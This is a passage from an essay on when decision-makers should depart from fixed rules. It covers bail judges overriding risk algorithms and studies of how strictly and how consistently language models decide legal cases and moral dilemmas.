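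The natural remedy is to keep the rule for ordinary cases and let people depart from it in unusual ones. The benefit depends on how well people choose the exceptions, which economists have measured for bail judges.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to give bail judges a risk score. Judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included a recommendation and some facts the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges. Judges could override the recommendation and often did, for defendants with low scores and high ones.

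A judge might override the algorithm because her values differ from its designers' and she wants to release more people, or because she thinks it has picked the wrong people. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, much as the New York bail study did. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her exceptions made the results worse. Her wish to release more people can't explain the difference, because the algorithm would have released just as many.

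By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their exceptions at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to their colleagues in experience, politics and leniency. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

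The successful judges differed from the others in their use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict the judges' own release decisions from the facts the first one used. The successful judges did better than this model of their decisions, so some of what was left out of the model was knowledge. The other judges did worse than the model, so what was left out in their case was mostly noise. When the researchers asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the successful ones put far more weight on mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the others put far more weight on demographic facts such as race.

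The less successful judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more of the low-risk defendants who came next, with no detectable effect on misconduct. This is occasion noise in working judges, which the kidney studies could not show. Elections may have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

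These figures depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. Without any assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrow the range by comparing strict and lenient judges, as the New York study did, and extrapolating from the pattern. Several ways of extrapolating gave similar answers, so 90% is a good estimate.

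Judges may also have made some of the apparent mistakes out of mercy. That explanation is weaker here than it was for young offenders in Virginia, because this city's law told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age, education or seriousness of charge, so a general leniency towards the young, for instance, can't explain them. If a judge released a man because his mother was dying and he then missed court, the decision would still count as a bad prediction. It would have been wrong under the city's law, though many people would think it was right.

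### Overrides in other jobs

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Another study they cite found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, could not be justified by anything measurable in how patients responded. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. The child protection teams in Colorado probably did well for a similar reason, since they had heard the new allegation, which the score did not take into account.

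People may also fail to override a rule when they should. US immigration officers use a risk tool when deciding whom to detain, and in June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers then became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations had become much more common. One would expect a much larger increase if the officers had been exercising independent judgment. Their supervisors also offset part of the increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

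So the bail judges made too many exceptions, and the immigration officers probably made too few. Meehl's warning applies only to the judges. Both groups could correct the rule, but the cases they corrected were a poor match for the cases it got wrong.

### Sympathy and precedent

The bail study could score exceptions because it had an outcome to check them against. For judgments without such an outcome, legal researchers have separately varied the law and how sympathetic a party is to see which changes the verdict.

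In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The precedent supported one side in some judges' version of the case and the other side in the rest. The defendant was also one of two men, who differed in legally irrelevant personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

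*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the judges with 91 students from elite law schools. The students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant, whereas the judges had done the opposite.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Like the students, it was strongly influenced by the precedent but not by how sympathetic the defendant was. This made it a formalist, meaning that it decided by the stated legal rule without regard to sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that a language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, they tried to change this by asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts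 but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The post argues that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students, so a model that resembles students probably lacks something. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point to an audience in April 2026, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

This argument assumes that judges learn from experience when to be moved by a defendant. They may have learned that, or they may have stopped paying close attention to precedents. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the researchers chose characteristics that should not have affected the appeal. If one war criminal has a better chance than another because he makes a better impression, his judges have been swayed, as the bail judge was by the polite young man, and have not done equity in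 Aristotle's sense. A fair test of equity would need a fact that the law omits but that most people, on reflection, think should count.

### When the judges were right 52% of the time

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave newer models a duller case in which the law was clearer. The case came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim arising from a car accident. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. One state's law capped the damages and the other's allowed full compensation.

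Klerman and Spamann told some judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow an open standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied where the accident happened, where the parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic.

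OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer 100% of the time, while the judges reached it 52% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve with two possible answers. This fits Klerman and Spamann's conclusion that there was at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions.

Posner and Saran accept that the scoring may have counted lawful discretion as error. They used the earlier study's definition of an error as a departure from the law, and they note that a judge applying an open standard may be using the freedom it gives her. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a law blog, Klerman and Spamann report that judges given South Dakota's standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the older fixed rule would have required. That could be habit, or it could be a defensible reading of the standard, since the place of the accident is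 one of the connections a judge may weigh.

But discretion can't explain most of the gap. Wyoming's rule gives judges no discretion, yet they did not follow the law significantly more often under the rule than under the standard. If half the judges decided under the standard, departures were equally common under both, and every departure from the standard was lawful, the judges' score would rise from 52% to 76%. The other 24% of decisions would still be departures from the rule.

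Klerman and Spamann found that many of the judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Those judges may have been making exceptions on grounds of equity, since a judge might well think it unjust to limit what an injured person can recover. If so, we would expect more exceptions for more sympathetic victims, but the researchers found no sign of that. The judges seem to have favoured claimants in general, which is a bias by the standard of the law, whether or not caps on damages are fair.

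The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who normally have clerks to research technical questions like this. The models may also have seen discussions of the original study in their training data. Still, a model that applies a choice-of-law rule correctly every time would do a clerk's work very well. The result's implications for exceptions are less clear, because nothing in the case gave anyone a good reason to depart from Wyoming's rule.

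### Law or justice, without a balance

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to testing equity directly. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on short cases in which the legal rule conflicted with justice. The decisions came from three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), members of the public, and legal professionals, including judges.

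Only the people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice, in both their reasoning and their verdicts, when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. Asking them to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, a greater change than Posner and Saran achieved, but they remained far more rigid than people.

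The verdicts of Katz and Zamir's models also varied far less than people's, probably in part because the models did not balance law against justice. Balancing them means deciding how much injustice is enough to set a rule aside, which is the part of the task on which people differ most.

Whoever writes the model's instructions therefore makes an important moral decision. The woman with the bread knife gets the two extra years if a court tells the model to apply the law, but telling it to do justice may mean that a landlord with a valid lease loses to any sympathetic tenant. A human judge can side with the landlord in most cases and with the tenant in an extreme one.

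Contracts show a similar pattern. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up a contractual right, or even shared the loss, when the other side fell into real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

One likely cause is the models' training data. Posner suggested in his lecture that AI systems train on the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, although these had a large effect on the result. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions, but would have much less chance to learn what influences those decisions.

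OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these experiments, so the findings may not describe current systems. The most relevant evidence suggests that newer models are, if anything, stricter. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version of the car accident case, while some other models made mistakes, as the judges did. But that case did not require them to weigh law against justice, and a model that follows a clear rule might still identify a good reason to break one.

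*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), from October, tests models with direct questions, such as whether judges should apply rules strictly or consider real-world consequences, and whether fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes. The answers are useful but weak evidence of how a model will decide a case. The federal judges wrote in strictly legal terms but decided on other grounds, and a model could do the reverse, endorsing flexibility in general but enforcing every lease.

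### What exceptions cost in consistency

A court that uses a rule can write exceptions into it, let judges override it, or send certain cases to a judge and leave the rest to the rule. The table compares these designs, assuming the noisy judge described earlier and 20 unusual cases in every 100. The last column shows how many of the 100 cases would come out differently if a second judge with the same habits had heard them.

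| Design | Correct verdicts | Verdicts that depend on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides everything | 70 | 34 |
| The rule decides everything | 80 | 0 |
| Half of the unusual cases become written exceptions | 90 | 0 |
| The judge may override the rule | 78 | 23 |
| The court refers flagged cases to the judge | 82.5 | 9.5 |

The table's override figures are for a hypothetical judge who recognises 30% of the unusual cases but also wrongly sees exceptions in 10% of the ordinary ones. Her overrides gain 6 correct verdicts and lose 8. The referral figures are for a hypothetical court that flags 15 of the 20 unusual cases but also 10 of the 80 ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, and other assumptions could reverse the order of the last two designs. But any design that sends cases back to the judge reintroduces some of her noise.

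### Exceptions written into the rule

A written exception does not make judgments less consistent, because it applies to everyone who meets its terms. A court could amend the sentencing table so that the two years for a knife do not apply to someone who was defending herself. Colorado's requirement to visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse is one such exception.

Someone has to foresee each exception, and past records help only with fairly common ones. If a fact turns up once in a thousand cases, a court needs 15,000 to 20,000 records to see it fifteen or twenty times, so the designers will usually have to use their own judgment to decide how much it should count. The exception that causes trouble next year may also be one that nobody has thought of.

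Drafters can cover unforeseen cases with a general phrase, such as "unless the result would be unjust". Although it is written into the rule, this phrase works like an override because each judge has to decide what is unjust, so the noise returns. Even a precise exception depends on someone finding the facts, and two judges may disagree about whether the husband was strangling his wife.

### Overrides with stated reasons

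Requiring reasons is meant to make people think before they depart from the rule, and to let others check whether they had a good reason. The war crimes experiment suggests that this check can fail. The judges' opinions discussed precedents and policy but did not mention the characteristics that had made such a difference to their decisions. Whether the judges concealed this influence or were unaware of it, a reviewer reading their opinions would have missed it.

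Asking judges for reasons may still help. Katz and Zamir found that asking for reasons affected people's verdicts, though it had little effect on the models'. A court could also use the collected reasons to see which exceptions judges keep making. If forty judges have declined to add the two years for a knife in cases of self-defence, the court can write that exception into the table so that it no longer depends on the judge.

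The bail results suggest restricting who may override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits all judges, because the best improve on the algorithm and most would do better to follow it. A court could give the power only to judges with a good record, but then a defendant's chance of an exception would depend on whether he was assigned one of the 10% of judges who had it. It would be fairer to let anyone apply for an exception and have those judges hear all the applications.

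That plan needs a record of outcomes, which a sentencing court doesn't have. The court would have to use reputation or seniority to choose who can make exceptions. In the bail study, experience did not distinguish the judges who beat the algorithm from those who did worse than a coin flip.

Overrides can also lean in one direction, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city. Before the judge saw a case, a pretrial officer could recommend departing from the algorithm with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend jail. Albright's finding that a lenient recommendation gives judges cover may explain this. An official who overrides a harsh recommendation takes the blame if the defendant commits a crime, while one who overrides a lenient recommendation risks little. Asking for reasons only when officials depart toward release would make that imbalance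 worse, so a court that wants reasons should ask for them in both directions.

### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

Referral keeps the judge away from most ordinary cases, where she is less accurate than the rule. In the invented example, each ordinary case the court refers to her loses 0.2 of a correct verdict on average, and each unusual one gains 0.3. Referral therefore increases the number of correct verdicts only if more than 40% of the flagged cases are unusual. The judge and the rule tied at the same percentage when each decided every case, because both calculations compare her accuracy with the rule's on a mix of ordinary and unusual cases.

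Sending flagged cases to a panel would not necessarily help. If three judges each have a 30% chance of noticing the decisive fact, and decide independently, the majority will be right only about 22% of the time, so the panel would be more consistent than one judge but less accurate. Referral works better if the person who receives the case has more time and knows why it was flagged. If that raised her accuracy in the 15 flagged unusual cases from 30% to 70%, the total would rise from 82.5 correct verdicts to 88.5. The Colorado trial gives some reason for optimism, since almost all of its benefit came in complicated cases.

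Referring the cases in which the program is least confident would mostly send humans close calls, where there may be little accuracy to gain. This rule can miss broken-leg cases, because a program with no information about legs may treat them as ordinary and make a confident but wrong prediction. Posner said in his lecture that when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about it. That is a reasonable wish about accountability, but it means accepting noise for its own sake.

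Katz and Zamir's results suggest a better way to choose which cases go to a judge, at least when the relevant facts are in the file. A model gives a legal verdict when told to follow the law and a different kind of verdict when told to do justice, so a court could ask for both and refer the case if they conflict. This would probably send the woman with the bread knife to a judge, but not a routine burglar. The method would need testing, because models might find some injustice in many cases and refer more than judges could handle.

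Some judges already refer cases in the opposite direction, from human to machine. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted a language model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, a question the usual sources did not settle. The answer did not decide the outcome of the case. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use Newsom's opinions as case studies in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, and warn that courts risk relying on these tools uncritically when judges use them without guidance.

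If the decisive fact is not in the file, only a person can supply it, usually the person whose case it is. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that natural justice gives people the right to argue about how a decision should go, so a legal decision-maker has to be open to persuasion while still exercising its own judgment. Allowing anyone to apply for a referral would respect that right and would catch decisive facts that no program could flag. But it would also make exceptions depend partly on who argues well, because a defendant with a good lawyer will find something unusual in his case more often than one who represents himself. A court that grants referrals on the strength of the argument would therefore replace some of the variation between judges with variation between lawyers.

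## How consistent language models are

These designs assume that the program treats like cases alike. A points table does, since it adds two years for a knife however the police report describes the knife. A language model processes the whole text of a case rather than checking a fixed list of facts, so rewording the case can change its verdict. Sometimes it also gives different verdicts on identical text.

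### Same text, different verdict

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "prison" a probability of 70% and "probation" 30%, two runs on the same file will agree only 58% of the time.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, "prison" keeps its 70% probability. At 0.5, that probability rises to about 84%, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Libert and colleagues, who tested models as agents in dilemmas such as the chemical leak, report that changing the temperature alone can shift a model's violation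 rate by up to 48 percentage points.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, companies process many users' requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a different batch size can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting shifts in token probabilities on several types of chip and found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The judgment in a close case could therefore depend on something as arbitrary as a judge's mood, such as how many other people were using the service at that moment.

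Special software can make a model's outputs identical whatever the batch. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a company may also replace the model without notice and keep the same name, which for a court would be like changing the judge. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to models from five companies, and the models did not all agree on 21 of them. Successive versions of one company's model would presumably agree more often.

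### Same case, different text

If a court froze the model and the software so that the same text always got the same verdict, Kahneman and colleagues would regard the system as free of noise. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, expects algorithms to reduce both noise and bias. The philosophers Carina Prunkl and Milo Phillips-Brown disagree.

In an Oxford talk, Prunkl and Phillips-Brown (2023) start from the definition of noise as unwanted variability. Many algorithms always give the same output for the same input. But two defendants who ought to get the same sentence rarely have identical files. If the algorithm responds to a difference that shouldn't matter, the resulting variation is just as unwanted as a human judge's.

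An extreme example is a program that jails every defendant whose case number is odd. It never contradicts itself, but its decisions are as arbitrary as coin tosses. Under the error equation, the spread in sentences among defendants who deserve the same one is noise, although it could also be called a bias against odd numbers, since anyone who knows the rule can predict the error. In practice, the program's flaw is easier to detect than a judge's moodiness because researchers can rerun the program with a different case number.

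Wording matters much less for a points table, which uses only its listed facts, than for a language model, which processes every word of the case description. Testing a language model for noise therefore requires rewording the case as well as repeating it.

### Quarrels told in different ways

The largest such test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had one model write altered versions. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They judged each original three times and made another 129,156 judgments on the altered versions.

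| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Small edits | Change of narrator | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |

The first column of figures gives the share of posts on which the three runs were not unanimous, and the others give the share of verdicts that changed. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this is largely within the models' ordinary noise, but that doesn't fit GPT-4.1, the steadiest model. When one of three runs differs from the other two, a random pair of runs disagrees two times in three, so two runs of GPT-4.1 disagreed on about 2.6% of posts, while small edits changed its verdict on 7.3%.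 Two runs of DeepSeek disagreed on about 8.9% of posts and small edits changed its verdict on 8.2%, so the edits made no visible difference.

Changing the narrator had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%, and using a more neutral first person changed 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts, covering every type of change, and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. However, the first-person version replaced the forum's crude question with "Am I at fault?", and someone can be at fault without being a jerk. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems. Some of the 24.3% may be a reasonable response to a slightly different story.

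For the last column, the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message in which a developer sets the model's task. This changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when they repeated the prompt unchanged. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts across the four models.

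Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the prompt affects verdicts more than changes to the story do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they tested the prompts on a smaller sample that represented each type of verdict equally. That sample contained many more quarrels in which no one or everyone was to blame, and those verdicts are the least stable. But the form of the prompt clearly matters. When the models got the story with no instruction to judge it, the share of answers blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, partly because many answers gave no verdict.

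These rates don't show whether models are more consistent than members of the public, who changed roughly 20% of their answers on kidney choices, because the tasks were different. The people chose between two patients in pairs that researchers had picked because they divided opinion, while the models sorted everyday quarrels, many of them easy, into several categories.

### A preference for "no"

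A fairer comparison gives people and models the same dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, did this in three studies, with 285, 474 and 491 participants. In the first, which used 22 dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than a representative sample of Americans, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing. The second study replicated this and found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards the answer "no". Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether someone should break a promise and when asked whether they should keep it.

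The paper's preprint names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and reports that GPT-4o did not show the bias towards "no". According to PsyPost, both biases persisted in the third study, which used more realistic everyday dilemmas.

Only the bias towards "no" makes a model contradict itself. A model that always favours inaction is consistent, and whether it is wrong is a moral question. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Neither staying on course nor turning is neutral, so an engineer who removes the omission bias has to take a side. The bias towards "no" is easier to condemn because the two answers about the promise can't both be right, though someone must still decide which one to keep.

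### Labels and positions

Sometimes a model's answer depends on little more than how the options are labelled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In the original data, the option that spared pets over humans came first about three times as often as it came second. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer pets.

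Oh and Demberg balanced the options and varied the prompt in 16 ways that should not have mattered. For Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four open models in this test, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8% of answers. Only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions, and the smaller models were far less consistent.

The inconsistency varied with the choice involved. Oh and Demberg also compared three versions of each prompt for cases that differed in only one respect. When the choice was between humans and pets, Llama 3.1 70B failed to give the same answer to all three versions about 16% of the time. When the choice was between men and women, it failed 70% of the time, close to the 75% that coin tosses would produce. So the model had a fairly stable preference for saving people, and probably no preference between the sexes. Most people would approve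 of that indifference, but the model's answer still shouldn't depend on the label.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these influences in newer models, using 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. The ten models came from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and Huang ran them in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The method asks whether a model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₂ the probability when "no" does. Then:

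**pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂**

A consistent model scores 0. A model that endorses the action 5% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it, and 96% of the time when "no" does, scores −0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning averaged −0.91 when "yes" came first on the page and −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, is the effect of the word itself, and the remaining −0.21 of the −0.91 score is the effect of its position.

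Huang also found that a yes–no test can hide a model's tendency to agree, because a bias towards the word "no" can cancel it out. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the ordinary yes–no test and would have passed it. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter meant what, the model showed a strong tendency, 0.42 out of a possible 1, to agree with whatever the question proposed. It tended to say that it approved of an act when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed the same act when asked whether it opposed it.

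All 23 configurations had at least one detectable bias, and newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but without reasoning its answers depended on the word, its position and the label.

### Irrelevant stories and relevant facts

An irrelevant text placed before a dilemma can also affect a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant texts and images, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They gave models a choice in which one option was clearly right, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant text, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right option fell by more than 30 percentage points on average.

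Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score, so much of the drop may come from the extra text rather than the text's mood. For GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, most of the effects on its judgments of other people's behaviour were too small to distinguish from chance. Shaw and colleagues took the idea from experiments on people, but the research on disgust shows that the effects in people are doubtful too.

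A model that never changed its verdict would also fail, because it would ignore facts that matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas with potentially relevant context added. They stressed the good that breaking a rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

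A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of similar size: about 12 points when the victim was a relative, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for better consequences. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to consequences. These shifts are noise only if the context should have made no difference, which depends on the job. Most people would forgive a father for smuggling medicine for his own child, but a judge shouldn't be more lenient with a smuggler because she can picture the child's suffering.

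*Incoherent by Design?* found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers it compared in some scenarios, and in hardly any in others. The researchers told each model to follow one moral theory, but their questions about each situation raised slightly different moral tensions, so it was sometimes reasonable for a model's answers to differ. The three models were also small, the largest having 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

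### Why the legal experiments found so little variation

These results are compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models' verdicts on short legal cases varied far less than people's, because repeating a prompt and rewording it test different things. Repeating a prompt to one model is like asking one judge the same question many times, which reveals only occasion noise. People in a group also differ in how severe they are and how they weigh the facts. A model's verdicts could easily vary less than a group's and still depend heavily on how the case is written up.

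Libert and colleagues found that rewording a dilemma, while keeping the stakes and every other relevant fact the same, changed a model's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points.

If a model recommends prison 99% of the time under one wording of a case and 1% under another, two runs with the same wording will agree about 98% of the time. A researcher who tested only one wording would call the model almost perfectly consistent. But if the wording each defendant gets depends on a clerk's habits, and both wordings are equally common, two defendants with the same case will get the same recommendation only half the time.

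The 99-point shift is the worst result Libert and colleagues found, not a typical one. Madur's results are much more reassuring. The five models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged each of 100 scenarios three times, and none varied its yes-or-no verdict on more than 7. Madur also wrote ten of the scenarios in two ways, and every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine cases. With only ten pairs, though, the true rate of reversals could be well above 10%. *ABHBench* (2026), which tested models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, found that their moral choices were more stable than their other choices, and that the order of the options had no significant effect on most of them.

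The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. In the Reddit study, verdicts that varied when the researchers repeated the prompt were more likely to change when they altered the story. Katz and Zamir told their models either to follow the law or to do justice, which may have turned hard cases into easy ones. The studies also tested different models. Huang's study of July 2026 tested the most recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so none of the results describes the leading models of late 2026.

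### Fixing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to use one model version, one temperature and one prompt for everybody. This removes the variation caused by moving the instructions or relabelling the options, but any slant in the chosen prompt then biases every case. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of an earlier study, shows how large that slant can be. In the footbridge dilemma, OpenAI's reasoning models favoured pushing the man in 43% to 71% of answers to some versions of the prompt. The earlier study used a single prompt and got a figure about ten times lower, perhaps because the prompt's phrasing triggered safety refusals.

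A fixed prompt also doesn't standardize how people describe cases. Even if a court gives a model the same instructions every time, one police officer may write a report in the first person and another in the third.

### Averaging over rewordings

A court could instead have the model judge several versions of each case and take the majority verdict. Suppose each version has an independent 80% chance of producing the model's usual verdict. Two defendants with the same case would then get the same verdict 68% of the time if the court used one version of each, and 89% if it used the majority of five. In a close case, where the chance is 55%, using five versions would raise agreement only from about 50% to 52%.

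Averaging over several versions of a question removes a bias only if the versions push the answer in different directions. Running one prompt a hundred times measures the bias in its answers precisely but doesn't remove it. Huang's results suggest asking both whether the model approves and whether it opposes, so that a bias towards either word, or towards agreeing with the question, cancels out. Sauter and Schirmer used three forms of each question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, or 60 answers per scenario. This takes little computing, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as a preference for inaction. Similarly, if the original report leaves out that the husband was strangling his wife, every rewording will leave it out too.

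Huang also removed the answer options, so the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model recorded which side they had taken. Recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the resulting verdicts correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same actions on a numerical scale. This method removes the effects of labels and positions, but a model could still judge a story differently when a different person narrates it.

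### Reasoning, examples and training

It is unclear how much reasoning improves consistency. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* attributes more robust answers to reasoning. But in the Reddit study, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, and the model that most often rechecked its conclusions was the least stable. The frequent rechecking may have been a result of uncertainty.

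Worked examples in the prompt can make a model's verdicts much more consistent, but they can also make other problems worse. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four chosen examples in their small model's prompt, the share of ambiguous dilemmas on which reversing the options changed the verdict fell from 14.3% to 2.1%, a bigger improvement than their training achieved. The model also sided with the narrator less often. But it classified 32 of 587 clear cases as impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing of a problem in 29% of posts, up from about 5%. Training made the model's moral verdicts steadier, but when it compared the quality of two arguments, its preference became more likely to change when their order changed.

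### Written criteria

Breaking a verdict into written criteria gives the model smaller and clearer questions. The best evidence on this comes from tests in which models grade work rather than judge moral cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model applied written criteria to 82 items twice and gave the same answer both times on 71 of them, or 87%. A specialised program that gives a probability for each criterion did better. On one set of items, only 2.9% of its verdicts changed across five passes, and all of those had probabilities close to 50%.

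The choice of criteria also causes variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a model that compares chatbots' answers changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. Telling the model to prioritize accuracy raised the share of changed outcomes by a further 6.7 percentage points, again with little effect on the overall score. Such changes may not matter to someone ranking chatbots, but they would matter to a defendant, who receives only one outcome.

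A court could also use the language model only to establish a list of facts, such as whether the defendant had a knife, and use a points table to calculate the sentence from them. The wording of a report could then affect the sentence only by changing the model's finding on one of those facts, which a lawyer could identify and dispute. But the court would lose the model's main advantage over a table, its ability to respond to facts nobody thought to list.

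## Whether treating everyone by one rule is fairer

A points table treats like cases alike, but it may treat them all badly. Suppose two men commit the same crime in the same circumstances, and each deserves two years in prison. An uneven court gives one man two years and the other four. A harsh court gives both four. The harsh court is more consistent, but it gets both sentences wrong, while the uneven court gets one right.

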